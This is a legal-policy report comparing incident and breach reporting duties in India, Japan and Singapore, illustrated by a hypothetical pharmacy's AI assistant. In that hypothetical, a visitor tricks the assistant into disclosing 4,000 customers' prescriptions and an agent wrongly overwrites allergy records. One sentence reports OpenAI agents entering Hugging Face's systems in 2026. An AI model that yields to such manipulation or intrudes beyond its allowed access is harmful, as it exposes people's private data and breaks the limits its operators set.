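CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). On 28 April 2022, it issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*, which created the duty to report incidents within six hours. Companies previously had to report "within a reasonable time", according to *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*, a note by the law firm Hunton. CERT-In said it made the change because the information it needed to investigate incidents was often missing or hard to get.

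The duty falls on service providers, intermediaries (such as online platforms), data centres, companies and government organisations. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as covering most businesses operating in India. Both the pharmacy and the software firm that hosts its assistant would therefore have to report, whereas data protection laws usually require only the controller to notify the regulator.

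The six hours start when the organisation notices the incident or when somebody else tells it. If a customer emails the pharmacy a screenshot of other people's prescriptions at 18:00 on a Friday, the report is due by midnight. A pharmacy that reads its inbox only on Monday could argue that the six hours started then, but the wording about being told by others suggests otherwise. The organisation does not get time to confirm the incident first, although it probably does under Vietnam's AI rules.

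A company can report by email, phone or fax. CERT-In's directions set no date for a final report, but the agency can order the company to supply more information in the form and by the time it specifies, including in near real time.

### Which incidents are on the list

An annex to the directions lists 20 types of incident. Many are attacks such as ransomware, denial of service and website defacement, while others, such as phishing, identity theft and fake mobile apps, are closer to fraud. "Data Breach" and "Data Leak" are separate entries, and neither sets a minimum number of people affected. The last few entries cover particular technologies, including cloud services, payment systems, robots and drones.

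The twentieth entry covers attacks or "malicious/ suspicious activities" that affect systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. Stealing a model's parameters or tampering with its training data would qualify. The pharmacy's March leak fits both this entry and the one for data leaks. It is therefore reportable in India whether or not tricking an assistant counts as an attack on a system, a question the company has to consider in Vietnam and South Korea.

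The pharmacy would not have to report the June overdose. Software that gives bad advice on its own does not fit the AI entry, because it has not been attacked and nobody has acted maliciously. The overdose also falls outside the definition of a cyber incident in rules from 2013. That definition, quoted in Hunton's note, begins broadly with "any real or suspected adverse event", but the rest of it is about security: unauthorised access, disrupted services, or data that someone changed without permission.

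The word "suspicious" complicates this a little. Suppose the assistant starts doubling doses for dozens of customers overnight, and engineers suspect that someone has altered its dosage table. That suspicion is probably enough to start the six-hour reporting period. If they find a week later that a faulty update caused the problem, the company has made a report it didn't have to make, with little harm done. If its engineers had assumed a bug at first, the company would have had no duty to report, so whether a dangerous failure is reported can depend on someone's first guess about the cause.

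The entries for leaks, by contrast, do not require an attacker. If a bug makes the assistant confuse two accounts and show one customer the other's prescriptions, the pharmacy has six hours to report it. The list does not distinguish between human and automated intruders. If OpenAI's agents had entered an Indian company's systems, as they entered Hugging Face's in 2026, the Indian company would have had to report the intrusion like any other. It is less clear whether the company that ran the agents would have to report it too.

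Read literally, the list would require a large bank to report every phishing email. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (May 2022) limit the six-hour deadline to severe incidents on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and cyber incidents that affect human safety. The FAQs cannot amend the directions, but a company that followed the FAQs would have a good defence. Small leaks are still reportable under the FAQs.

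### Logs

Organisations must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, within Indian jurisdiction, and give them to CERT-In when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders it. They must also synchronise their clocks with government time servers or an equally accurate source, so that investigators can line up records from different companies.

In India, a pharmacy that kept no logs of its assistant, as in the South Korean example, would already be breaking the directions. But the directions do not specify whether a log must contain the text of each conversation. Server logs that record only times and addresses would show that a visitor used the assistant, but not whose prescriptions it printed.

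Under section 70B(7) of the Information Technology Act, failing to follow the directions or supply information is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. For company managers, the possible prison term is a more personal threat than most of the fines in this field.

### What companies objected to, and what CERT-In answered

In May 2022, eleven trade associations, representing mainly US, European and Asian technology companies, wrote to CERT-In about the directions. They argued that CERT-In had not explained why it chose six hours, and asked for 72. They also objected to having to keep logs in India. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, listed the six-hour rule first among the new requirements in its *Internet Impact Brief* (2022).

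CERT-In kept the six-hour deadline, but its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* let a company send what it knows within six hours and add the rest within a reasonable time, which addresses much of the complaint about the short window. The FAQs also allow companies to store logs abroad if they can produce them for CERT-In in reasonable time. CERT-In responded in the FAQs to the suggestion that it had rushed, saying it had based the draft on earlier consultations with industry and had consulted stakeholders again in March 2022.

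Ministers were less flexible about a separate rule requiring providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, to keep customers' names and addresses for at least five years. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told providers unwilling to comply that they could leave India, and several removed their servers. The directions took effect on 27 June 2022, but small businesses had until September.

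CERT-In's case for the six-hour deadline was stronger than its critics' case against it once the agency accepted incomplete reports, because an organisation that has just seen customer records on a website can write three sentences about it in that time. The remaining weakness is that a company has to classify an event quickly and on its own, with the threat of prison if it gets the answer wrong.

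The government has told Parliament that CERT-In recorded about 1.39 million incidents in 2022 and 2.04 million in 2024. These totals do not measure companies' compliance, because they combine incidents that organisations reported with incidents that CERT-In tracked itself. The rise could reflect more attacks, better monitoring or more reporting.

### The duty that starts on 13 May 2027

Until May 2027, no general Indian law requires a company to tell people that it has leaked their data. Section 8(6) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, will introduce this duty, and Rule 7 of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) supplies the details. Indian law calls the controller a "data fiduciary" and the person the data describes a "data principal".

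Once a controller becomes aware of a breach, it will have three things to do:

1. Tell each affected person without delay, in plain language, what happened and when, what it is likely to mean for them, what the company is doing, how they can protect themselves and whom they can contact.
2. Tell the Data Protection Board without delay about the nature, extent, timing and location of the breach and its likely impact.
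3. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, send the Board a detailed report on the causes, the remedies, any findings about who was responsible and the notices it has sent to individuals.

The Board can extend the 72-hour deadline if the company asks in writing. "Without delay" has no fixed time limit, but a company that reports a leak to CERT-In the same day will find it hard to justify waiting until the following week to tell the Board.

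Rule 7 has no minimum number of affected people and no harm threshold. A clinic that emails one patient's results to another will have to notify the first patient and the Board, then send the Board a detailed report. South Korea also requires notice to individuals for every leak, but only some leaks must be reported to its regulator.

The Act's definition of a breach is also broad, and includes unauthorised processing and the accidental disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss of access to personal data, where this compromises the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Ransomware that locks a database may therefore be reportable even if the attackers copy nothing, as the security company K7 points out in Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026).

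Suppose the pharmacy gives an AI agent access to its customer files, and the agent overwrites the allergy records of 300 people by mistake. The AI entry on CERT-In's list does not apply, because there was no attack. But the agent has altered personal data and damaged its integrity, so from May 2027 the pharmacy will have to tell all 300 customers and the Board. It would not have to notify anyone if the agent gave those customers dangerous advice but left their records intact.

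The company also has to notify affected people through their user account or a means of communication that they registered with it, and some people may have neither. If a customer orders medicine for her father and the assistant later reveals his name and diagnosis, he is affected, but he has no account and may never have given the pharmacy an address. AI companies will often have this problem because the files that people upload to assistants contain a lot of information about others.

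Rule 7 places no duty on processors, so the software firm does not have to notify the Board or the customers. The pharmacy depends on its contract to make the firm report leaks to it quickly. The firm must still report to CERT-In, which may know about a leak before the pharmacy does.

| | In force now | From 13 May 2027, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | CERT-In directions (2022) | Data protection Act, section 8(6); Rule 7 |
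| Trigger | 20 types of incident, including any data leak | Any personal data breach |
| Who reports | Any organisation that notices the incident | The controller |
| Recipient | CERT-In | Data Protection Board and each affected person |
| Start of the clock | Noticing, or hearing of it from someone else | Becoming aware |
| Deadline | 6 hours | Without delay; detailed report to the Board within 72 hours |
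| Log retention | 180 days | One year, for logs that help to detect and investigate unauthorised access to personal data |
| Maximum penalty | A year in prison, a fine, or both | 200 crore rupees |

The accounting firm EY's guide *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025) lists a maximum penalty of 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees, a little over $20 million) for failing to give notice of a breach. The maximum for weak security is 250 crore. In South Korea, SK Telecom's fine for late notice was a tiny fraction of its penalty for poor security, but India's two maximums are close together, so a company could be fined nearly as much for not reporting a breach as for the weak security that allowed it. The Board will have to consider the gravity and duration of a violation, so a clinic that forgot to report one misdirected email should not be fined anywhere near the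 maximum.

### Will the date hold, and will anyone be there?

The date is still 13 May 2027. An explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, gives 14 November 2025 as the day the ministry issued the Rules, which would put the start 18 months later on 14 May. The Gazette notification is dated 13 November, however, and the rules on consent managers, which were due exactly a year after publication, took effect on 13 November 2026. (A consent manager is a licensed service through which people give and withdraw permission to use their data.)

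In January 2026 the ministry proposed cutting the 18 months to 12 for companies that hold personal data, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout*. Breach reporting would then have begun in November 2026. The ministry also proposed that some provisions start immediately. *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026), a note by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, lists these provisions. They include rules on transfers abroad and government requests for information, but not the breach rule.

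The ministry evidently did not adopt the 12-month plan. Two days after the consent manager rules began, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) still gave 13 May 2027 as the start date for breach reporting and penalties. The government's October 2026 order on difficulties in the Act does not change that date. *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (India Briefing, 2026) says the order covers audits and consent for children and people with disabilities.

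The Board's readiness is a bigger doubt. The rules that establish it have applied since November 2025, and its website now accepts applications from consent managers, but it has no members. The ministry advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. An official said that the ministry had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

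Rule 7 will bind companies from 13 May even if the Board has no members, and the duty to tell individuals does not depend on the Board. But without members, the Board could not grant extra time or impose a penalty. If five members took office in the spring, they would have only weeks to prepare for a reporting duty that covers every breach in the country.

### Should companies report every breach?

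The best argument for India's approach is that the company responsible for a breach doesn't decide whether it is harmful enough to report. Under a risk-based threshold, companies may underestimate the harm, much as Coupang's first notices described a leak as an exposure. A threshold based on the number of records would exclude a breach that sends a single psychiatric record to an employer. A regulator that receives every report could also spot patterns across small breaches. If 50 clinics using the same AI assistant each leaked two records, no clinic would notice the pattern on its own.

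The Board may, however, receive more breach notices than it can review. If only 1 percent of the 2.04 million incidents that CERT-In recorded in 2024 involved personal data, the Board would receive about 20,000 notices a year, or about 80 every working day, each followed by a detailed report. The 1 percent is a guess, and counting misdirected emails, which are seldom reported to CERT-In, would raise the total. A small staff would have to ignore most of the notices, possibly including serious ones.

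Individuals may also stop reading their notices, as may happen with South Korea's new warnings of possible leaks. Kesari's results for US state laws give this worry some support. Requiring notice to a regulator was associated with less identity theft, but having no exemption for low-risk breaches was associated with more.

That evidence is American, but it suggests that the duty to report every breach is easier to defend for reports to the Board than for notices to individuals. A regulator with the staff to design such a system can sort reports by software, publish totals and open only the worrying files, which individuals can't do with the letters they receive. India could keep the report to the Board for every breach and limit letters to cases where people are at risk or have some action to take. That would require amending section 8(6) of the Act, which itself requires notice to each affected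 person, so the ministry cannot make the change by rewriting Rule 7.

### The AI incident database

India's policy on AI itself is voluntary. The ministry issued its guidelines on 5 November 2025. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes them as principles, recommendations and practical guidance for all sectors. They propose a national database of AI incidents. EY's *AI governance guidelines* presents the database as a safety measure that adds no new compliance burden, so companies would not have to report to it.

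The idea predates the guidelines. In June 2025, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) reported that the government was drafting a standard for recording and classifying AI failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions, with the aim of understanding AI's risks to critical infrastructure. *AI Incident Reporting*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, goes further and sets out a design for a national scheme, including a dedicated authority to run the database.

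The database does not appear to have opened by December 2026, and no Indian rule requires companies to report an AI incident as such. They must report one only if it is also a type on CERT-In's list or, from May 2027, if it is a personal data breach.

A voluntary database could still collect cases like the June overdose, which no compulsory duty in India covers. But the pharmacy would have little reason to report one, since the report could help the injured customer sue. Vietnam has partly addressed this problem by providing that a report is not by default an admission of fault. India could offer the same protection. It could also take reports from the hospital that treated the customer, which has much less to lose by reporting.

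## What must be reported in Japan, and what will the 2026 amendment change?

Since April 2022, Japan has required companies that leak personal data to tell both a regulator and the people affected. India will require the same from May 2027, but unlike India, Japan limits the duty to four kinds of leak. Companies must make the first report within about three to five days. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed an amendment in July 2026 that will let companies notify fewer individuals, but that change may not take effect until 2028. Neither the data law nor Japan's 2025 AI law requires a report when an AI system injures someone.

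### The four triggers

Japan's regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission, which is separate from the South Korean body of the same name. Article 26 of the data law, which the government publishes in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), requires companies to report leaks, loss or damage likely to harm people's rights and interests. The Act leaves the Commission to define these cases, and Article 7 of the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Rules for Enforcement of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2016) lists four.

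| Trigger | Examples that count | Reports, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information, such as medical history | A lost USB stick with patients' dispensing records | 10,603 (61.9%) |
| Data whose misuse could cause financial loss | Credit card numbers; the login and password for a payment service | 3,525 (20.6%) |
| A possible wrongful purpose | Hacking; theft of documents; an employee who takes customer data | 3,822 (22.3%) |
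| More than 1,000 people | A newsletter that shows every member's email address to all the others | 883 (5.2%) |

The examples come from the Commission's guidance for businesses, a leaflet called *個人データの漏えい等報告について* and a 2022 slide deck from its secretariat. The shares total more than 100 percent because one leak can meet several triggers.

The first three triggers have no minimum number of people, but the fourth requires at least 1,001, so a leak of 1,000 ordinary email addresses is reportable in South Korea but not in Japan. According to the slides, a leak of addresses, phone numbers or bank account details alone does not automatically meet the financial-loss trigger. None of the triggers applies to data the company has protected with advanced encryption.

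The pharmacy's March leak meets the first trigger because it exposed prescriptions, and the fourth because it involved 4,000 people. It probably also meets the third, since the visitor worded the request to get other people's records. As in India, the pharmacy must therefore report the leak whether or not tricking an assistant counts as an attack.

Since April 2024, the third trigger has also covered information that a company is about to collect and intends to keep as personal data, according to the Japanese law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2024). If a criminal alters the pharmacy's web page so that everything customers type to the assistant also goes to the criminal's server, the pharmacy must report the theft even though its own database is untouched.

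The duty covers loss of and damage to data as well as leaks. If an AI agent overwrote the allergy records of 300 customers and the pharmacy could not restore them, it would have to report this in Japan today under the first trigger. India will not require such a report until May 2027. If the pharmacy could restore the records from a backup, it would probably not have to report, because the leaflet's ransomware example concerns data that the company cannot recover.

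### When a leak is only possible

Each trigger covers situations that "occurred or possibly occurred". Under the Commission's guidelines, a leak counts as possible when the known facts suggest one but do not prove it.

Suppose a configuration error leaves the assistant's chat logs at a public web address for three weeks. If the pharmacy has no record of who visited the address, it cannot rule out that a stranger read the logs, so it has to report a possible leak. If complete access records show no outside visitor, it can reasonably conclude that no leak happened and, as in South Korea, may not have to report.

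Unlike South Korea's new duty to warn individuals, Japan's rule on possible leaks also covers the report to the regulator.

### Three to five days, then 30 or 60

Article 8 of the Rules requires a preliminary report "promptly" after the company becomes aware of the situation. The three-to-five-day figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Security Requirements and Breach Notification* (2025). A report on the sixth day is therefore not automatically unlawful, but the company would need a good explanation.

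The preliminary report covers the kinds of data, the number of people affected, the cause, any further harm, the steps taken and the plan to prevent a repeat. The company need only include what it knows at the time. The final report covers the same points in full. The Rules require it within 30 days of awareness, or within 60 days if someone may have acted for a wrongful purpose. The longer period makes sense because tracing an intruder usually takes longer than investigating an accident such as a misaddressed letter.

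The guidelines count the day of awareness as day one and include weekends and holidays. If the pharmacy learned of its leak on 2 March, the preliminary report would be due at about the end of that week. The final report would be due on 30 April, or on 31 March if the visitor turned out to be a confused customer with no wrongful purpose. The pharmacy may not know which until well into April, so it would be safer to aim for the earlier date.

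Coupang and the South Korean authorities disputed who in a company has to know about a breach before the reporting clock starts. Under Japan's guidelines, the company is aware as soon as any of its departments is. A customer service team that receives a complaint about leaked prescriptions can therefore start the clock before the legal or security staff hear about it.

Some companies miss these deadlines. The Commission's guidance to hacked companies in the year to March 2026 included cases where poor internal communication had seriously delayed the report. Japan's telecommunications regulator, which has its own reporting rules, has also received late reports. *Japan Trends and Developments* (Kudo, Konno and Inukai, 2026) describes a mobile carrier that did not promptly check whether an outsider with stolen passwords could read customers' communications. Its first report was more than three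 months late, and the regulator responded with administrative guidance.

### Individuals and suppliers

A company that has to report a leak must also notify the people affected. It must do so promptly "depending on the relevant situation", but there is no fixed deadline in days. The notice covers what happened, which data was involved, the cause and any further harm. If the company cannot reach someone, it can use an alternative such as a public announcement.

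Article 26 requires processors as well as controllers to report. But the software firm that hosts the pharmacy's assistant no longer has to report to the Commission or write to customers if it promptly tells the pharmacy about the leak. If it tells no one, the firm itself breaks the law, so it has a stronger reason to tell the pharmacy than a processor has under the GDPR. The guidelines treat the pharmacy as aware of the leak, at the latest, when the firm's notice arrives.

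Some suppliers fall outside this arrangement. The Commission does not regard a cloud company as a processor if, both under its contract and in practice, it does not handle the personal data stored on its servers. The law firm Miyake's *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026) warns that the exception does not cover a cloud company that in fact handles the data. An AI company that analyses customers' conversations to improve its model would find it hard to argue that it only stores them.

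### What the Commission receives

The Commission and the ministries that act for it processed 17,139 reports from the private sector in the year to March 2026, down from 19,056 a year earlier. Including reports from government bodies, the total was 19,417, the second-highest on record, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*.

Most reports concern small breaches and have little to do with computers. Miyake's summary of the Commission's annual report shows that 93.6 percent of private-sector cases involved 1,000 people or fewer. Only 121 incidents affected more than 50,000 people. Of the reports the Commission received directly, 76.9 percent concerned paper alone. Companies attributed 8,961 leaks to their own staff handing or sending something to the wrong person, and 1,256 to unauthorised access at the company, at a contractor or at an unknown point.

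These figures reflect the first trigger. If a pharmacist gives Mr Sato's printed prescription to another customer, who brings it back ten minutes later, the pharmacy has leaked sensitive information about one person. It must file a preliminary and a final report and notify Mr Sato.

Very few reports lead to formal action. In the same year the Commission gave guidance or advice 455 times, issued two recommendations and made one order. The recommendations and the order all concerned brokers who sold lists of names knowing that the lists might reach fraud gangs. The Commission cannot itself fine a company for failing to report a leak. It can recommend and then order compliance, and the company risks criminal punishment only if it disobeys the order.

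### Fewer letters to individuals

The amending law, Act No. 56 of 2026, passed on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July. It resulted from a review that Japan's data law requires every three years. In its January 2026 reform policy, the Commission described that review as going back to basic questions, including whether a practice actually affects people's rights and how well companies govern their data.

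The amended Article 26(2) will let a company use an alternative measure instead of notifying individuals when this is unlikely to leave their rights and interests unprotected. The current law allows this only when notifying them is difficult. The Commission has not yet written the rules defining these low-risk cases. Miyake expects the relevant factors to include the type of data, who received it, whether the company got it back and whether the people affected need to act to protect themselves. A file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner who confirms deleting it would be low-risk. The pharmacy's March leak would not be, because an unknown visitor has the prescriptions.

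The Commission's own figures provide the best argument for the change. Thousands of letters a year concern paper documents that somebody soon returned, and the recipients can do nothing useful in response. Kesari's US results on low-risk breaches also fit the Commission's approach, though they concern identity theft.

The objection is that the company that made the mistake decides how much it matters. Mr Sato may care a great deal that a neighbour has read his prescription, however quickly the paper came back. Both houses of the Diet attached resolutions asking the Commission to define the exempt cases and the criteria clearly enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Baker McKenzie notes that the change does not alter the duty to report to the authorities, so the Commission will still see the cases in which a company chose not to notify the people affected. After receiving a report, the Commission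 already checks whether the company notified people properly.

Reporting may become simpler later. Kudo and colleagues describe two ideas in the reform policy: excusing companies from the preliminary report if a third party has verified their systems, and letting them report minor errors in batches at fixed intervals. Since the Rules require the preliminary report, the Commission could probably make both changes without another vote in the Diet. Batches would suit the misdirected prescription but would suit AI less well, because a small leak from an assistant may be the first sign of a fault that affects every customer.

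### Fines that leave out security failures

The amendment gives the Commission its first power to fine companies. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) sets out five conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- The company committed a listed violation, such as acquiring data by deception or giving it to others without the required consent.
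- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The fine corresponds to what the company received, but rises for repeat offenders and falls for companies that report their own violations. It does not apply to poor security or to failing to report a leak. If the pharmacy sold 50,000 prescription histories without consent for 30 million yen, it could owe about 30 million yen. If it lost the same records because it ignored a known software flaw, it would owe nothing under this system. South Korea's large penalty against SK Telecom, by contrast, was for weak security.

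Opposition parties called the system insufficient, with some reason. If a fine takes only a company's gains, and only when the Commission catches it, breaking the law can still be profitable on average. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the expected fine for the sale above is 7.5 million yen, against 30 million yen in income. Critics also objected that the bill did not let consumer groups sue, a change the Commission had postponed in its January reform policy. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026), the 1,000-person limit reflects business concerns that broader penalties could discourage legitimate uses of data.

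The government told the Diet that it had to start small because the system is new, and that later reviews would consider adding security failures. Another argument for leaving them out is that the regulator currently cannot fine a hacked company for the weakness its report reveals, and a large fine might make some companies less willing to report. It is unclear from the figures whether this would happen, because nobody knows how many leaks companies hide.

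### Personal data for AI training

The amendment's most disputed provision lets companies give personal data to others without consent if the recipient uses it only to produce statistics or similar general findings, which can include training an AI model. The provision covers medical histories, even with names attached. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a smaller group proposed excluding sensitive data, but the upper house rejected the change.

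Under the exception, more companies will hold sensitive records about people they have never dealt with, and a leak of even one such record is reportable. An AI developer that received hospital records this way would normally have to report a leak itself, because it is an independent recipient, not the hospital's processor. It may not have contact details for the patients, many of whom would then learn of the leak only from a public announcement, if at all.

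Misuse is harder to detect. If the developer secretly used the records to score individual patients' health, it would break the new rules and could be fined. But the guidelines don't count deliberate sharing as a leak, so Article 26 would probably not require a report. Vietnam's rule might require one, because it covers violations as well as leaks. Japan's amendment partly closes the gap by letting the Commission order a company to notify the people concerned or announce a violation publicly, but it has to find out about the violation first.

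The amendment also forbids processors to use a client's data for anything beyond the work they were hired to do. For example, the software firm could not train a general model on the pharmacy's chat logs. Some processors that only follow instructions will be exempt from certain duties, provided their contracts cover prescribed points, including notifying the client of data breaches.

### When the amendment starts

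The 2026 amendment's tougher criminal penalties, and its new offence of obtaining personal data by fraud, threats or similar means, start on 17 January 2027. The other changes, including the fines and the new rule on notifying individuals, will start on a date the Cabinet sets. None of the changes to breach notices or fines applies in December 2026.

A&O Shearman gives 17 July 2028 as the latest date the amendment can take effect, while Miyake gives 16 July. Miyake is probably right, because the law counts the two years starting on the day of promulgation, 17 July 2026. Miyake adds that the new rule on notice to individuals will cover only incidents after it takes effect, and that companies will not owe fines for earlier conduct.

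### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, does not require anyone to report an incident. Under Article 16, the government must analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no penalties.

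Under the Act, the government would therefore learn of the June overdose only if someone other than the pharmacy reported it. Officials could then ask the pharmacy what happened and advise it to change the assistant, but they could not punish it for failing to report the overdose.

The AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries published in 2024, go a little further. They ask developers of advanced AI to work toward sharing information about incidents with governments, industry and researchers. This request comes from the Hiroshima Process, a Group of Seven (G7) initiative that has its own voluntary reporting framework. The request has no deadline and is aimed at the developer of the underlying model, who may never hear of the patient.

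### Attacks on essential infrastructure

Designated operators of essential infrastructure, such as electricity, railways, telecommunications and banking, have a further duty under the Act on Prevention of Damage caused by Unjust Acts against Important Computers, one of the two active cyber defence laws that the Diet passed in May 2025. Article 5 requires them to report when an attack compromises their important computers, or when they notice events that could lead to a compromise. Reports go to the minister for the sector and to the Prime Minister. The Act leaves the timing and content to ministerial orders. An operator that ignores an order to correct a failure to report can be fined up to 2 million yen (about $13,000).

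This duty had to take effect within 18 months of the law's promulgation on 23 May 2025, so it has applied to operators since November 2026 at the latest. The law's powers to analyse communications data have a later deadline, in 2027.

The duty covers hostile acts. If an intruder tampered with the AI system that schedules a railway's trains, the railway would have to report the tampering. If a faulty update made the same system send two trains onto one track, Article 5 would not apply, though railway safety rules might. Under China's Measures, a software defect can count as a cybersecurity incident, so they could cover both cases.

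A hacked company may also have to file with the data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and the police while it is still restoring its systems. Miyake's *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (2025) describes complaints that this burden was excessive. Since 1 October 2025, companies have been able to use a common form for ransomware and for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working. The Commission, the police and several ministries accept the form. The Commission also plans to align its forms and contact points with the new infrastructure law. In July 2026 it drafted a change to its notice on other accepted ways to file (個人情報保護委員会, *資料2-2 個人情報の保護に関する法律施行規則第八条第三項第一号及び第二号並びに第四十四条第三項*, 2026).

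The common form was not designed for failures specific to AI. A hospital whose files were locked by ransomware could use it to send the same report to several agencies, but the pharmacy whose AI assistant was manipulated into printing prescriptions would have to use the Commission's ordinary form.

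## When does Singapore's three-day deadline start?

Singapore gives a company three calendar days to report a personal data breach, counted from the day it concludes that the law requires a report. Reaching that conclusion can take weeks. The limit has applied since 1 February 2021, when the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020* made breach notification compulsory. Banks and operators of critical infrastructure have much shorter deadlines, which start when they discover or become aware of an incident. Singapore has only voluntary guidance for AI incidents that involve neither a data breach nor a failure in one of those sectors.

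### From suspicion to report

The three-day deadline runs from the day an organisation assesses that a data breach is notifiable. Section 26D of the Personal Data Protection Act requires the organisation to report the breach to the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) as soon as practicable, and no later than three calendar days after the day of that assessment. Section 26C requires it to carry out the assessment "in a reasonable and expeditious manner" once it has "reason to believe" that a breach has affected data it holds or controls.

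The Act does not set a number of days for the assessment. The 30 calendar days that many summaries mention come from the PDPC's *Guide on Managing and Notifying Data Breaches Under the PDPA* (2021). They start when the organisation has credible grounds to believe a breach occurred, whether it found the problem itself or heard of it from the public or a supplier. An organisation that needs longer should be ready to explain why. The guide is not law, but it is the best indication of what the PDPC considers reasonable, and unreasonable delay in the assessment breaches the Act.

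The day of the assessment does not count toward the three days. In the guide's example, an organisation that decides on 1 January that a breach is notifiable must report it by 4 January. Weekends count, so the deadline for a Thursday decision is Sunday.

The 2020 Act already contained both the three-day limit and the phrase "as soon as practicable". Some 2026 summaries are misleading on this point, including one from Global Law Experts that presents the limit as a recent replacement for the vaguer phrase. The amendment that took effect on 2 March 2026 changed only regulation 12 of the PDPC's *Personal Data Protection Regulations 2021* (2021), which lists the certifications that a company abroad can hold to receive data from Singapore. The separate regulations on breach notification last changed in October 2024, when the government updated a reference to adoption law.

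### Harm to one person, or 500 people

A breach is notifiable if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm to someone, or if it is likely to be of significant scale. The PDPC's *Personal Data Protection (Notification of Data Breaches) Regulations 2021* set the threshold for significant scale at 500 people, half of South Korea's threshold for ordinary data. The harm test has no minimum number of people, so a breach of one record can be notifiable.

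The regulations also list data whose exposure automatically counts as significant harm if it appears with a person's full name, alias or identity number. The main entries are:

- **Money:** pay, income, card and bank account numbers, debts, creditworthiness and insurance policies
- **Health:** sexually transmitted diseases, HIV, schizophrenia, addiction, abortion, and organ, egg or sperm donation
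- **Family and safety:** adoption, abuse, attempted suicide, child protection cases and the identity of sexual offence victims

An account name leaked together with its password qualifies too, even without the owner's name. Public data does not count unless the breach made it public.

The pharmacy would have to report its March leak to the PDPC because it involved 4,000 people. The harm test is harder to apply. The list includes prescriptions for HIV medicine but not for blood thinners. However, the Act's general test also covers harm that the list omits, and the guide counts psychological and reputational harm. The pharmacy would have to judge whether a stranger's knowledge of someone's heart condition harms that person significantly. In South Korea and Japan, exposing medical history is enough on its own to require a report.

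Section 26B(4) excludes from notification any unauthorised access, use, copying or modification that happens only within an organisation. For example, a pharmacist who looks up a neighbour's medicines out of curiosity causes a breach that is not notifiable. The exclusion probably also covers an AI agent that overwrites 300 customers' allergy records by mistake, a mistake that would be reportable in Japan now and in India from May 2027. It may not cover deletion, because it does not mention "disposal". On a literal reading, an agent that erased 500 customers' records could cause a notifiable breach, even though scrambling them would not.

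### Telling customers

An organisation has to notify individuals only if the breach meets the harm test. If the assistant had printed 4,000 names and addresses and nothing else, the pharmacy would have to tell the PDPC but might not have to tell its customers.

When an organisation must notify affected people, it does so at the same time as it reports to the PDPC or afterwards. The Act sets no number of days, but under the guide, the organisation should notify them as soon as practicable. The notice must explain how the organisation learned of the breach, which of the person's data is involved, what harm could follow, what the organisation has done in response, and what the person can do.

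An organisation need not notify individuals if significant harm is unlikely because it acted quickly enough or already had protection in place, such as encryption. It can also apply to the PDPC for a waiver. The police or the PDPC can forbid it from notifying individuals, for example to protect an investigation. An organisation that plans not to notify individuals must give the PDPC its legal grounds.

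### Suppliers

A processor, which Singapore calls a data intermediary, must tell its client about a suspected breach "without undue delay". The client, not the processor, decides whether the breach is notifiable, and its duty to assess starts when it receives the processor's message. Several days could therefore pass before the pharmacy hears from the software firm that hosts its assistant and begins its assessment.

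A company can be a processor without a written contract. In *SESAMi (Singapore) Pte Ltd, Abecha Pte Ltd* (2025), a parent company ran a shared drive that held its subsidiary's customer data, and ransomware encrypted it. The two companies had no written contract, but the PDPC held that the parent was the subsidiary's processor. The same reasoning would apply to a parent company that runs one AI assistant for all its subsidiaries.

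According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the Act also binds organisations with no office in Singapore, but it does not bind public agencies. A supplier that processes data for an agency must tell the agency about a breach.

### The same leak, 26 days apart

Suppose two online pharmacies rent the same AI assistant from a software firm. On 1 March the firm tells both that strangers have been able to read customers' chats. Each pharmacy has had the names and addresses of 600 people exposed, but neither knows this yet.

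The first pharmacy keeps good logs. It counts the victims on 3 March, concludes that the breach is notifiable and must tell the PDPC by 6 March. The second has no usable logs and hires investigators, who finish on 29 March, so its report is due on 1 April. Both pharmacies assess the breach within 30 days, but the better-prepared one has to report 26 days earlier. If the deadline ran for 72 hours from detection, as it does for personal data in Vietnam, both reports would be due on 4 March.

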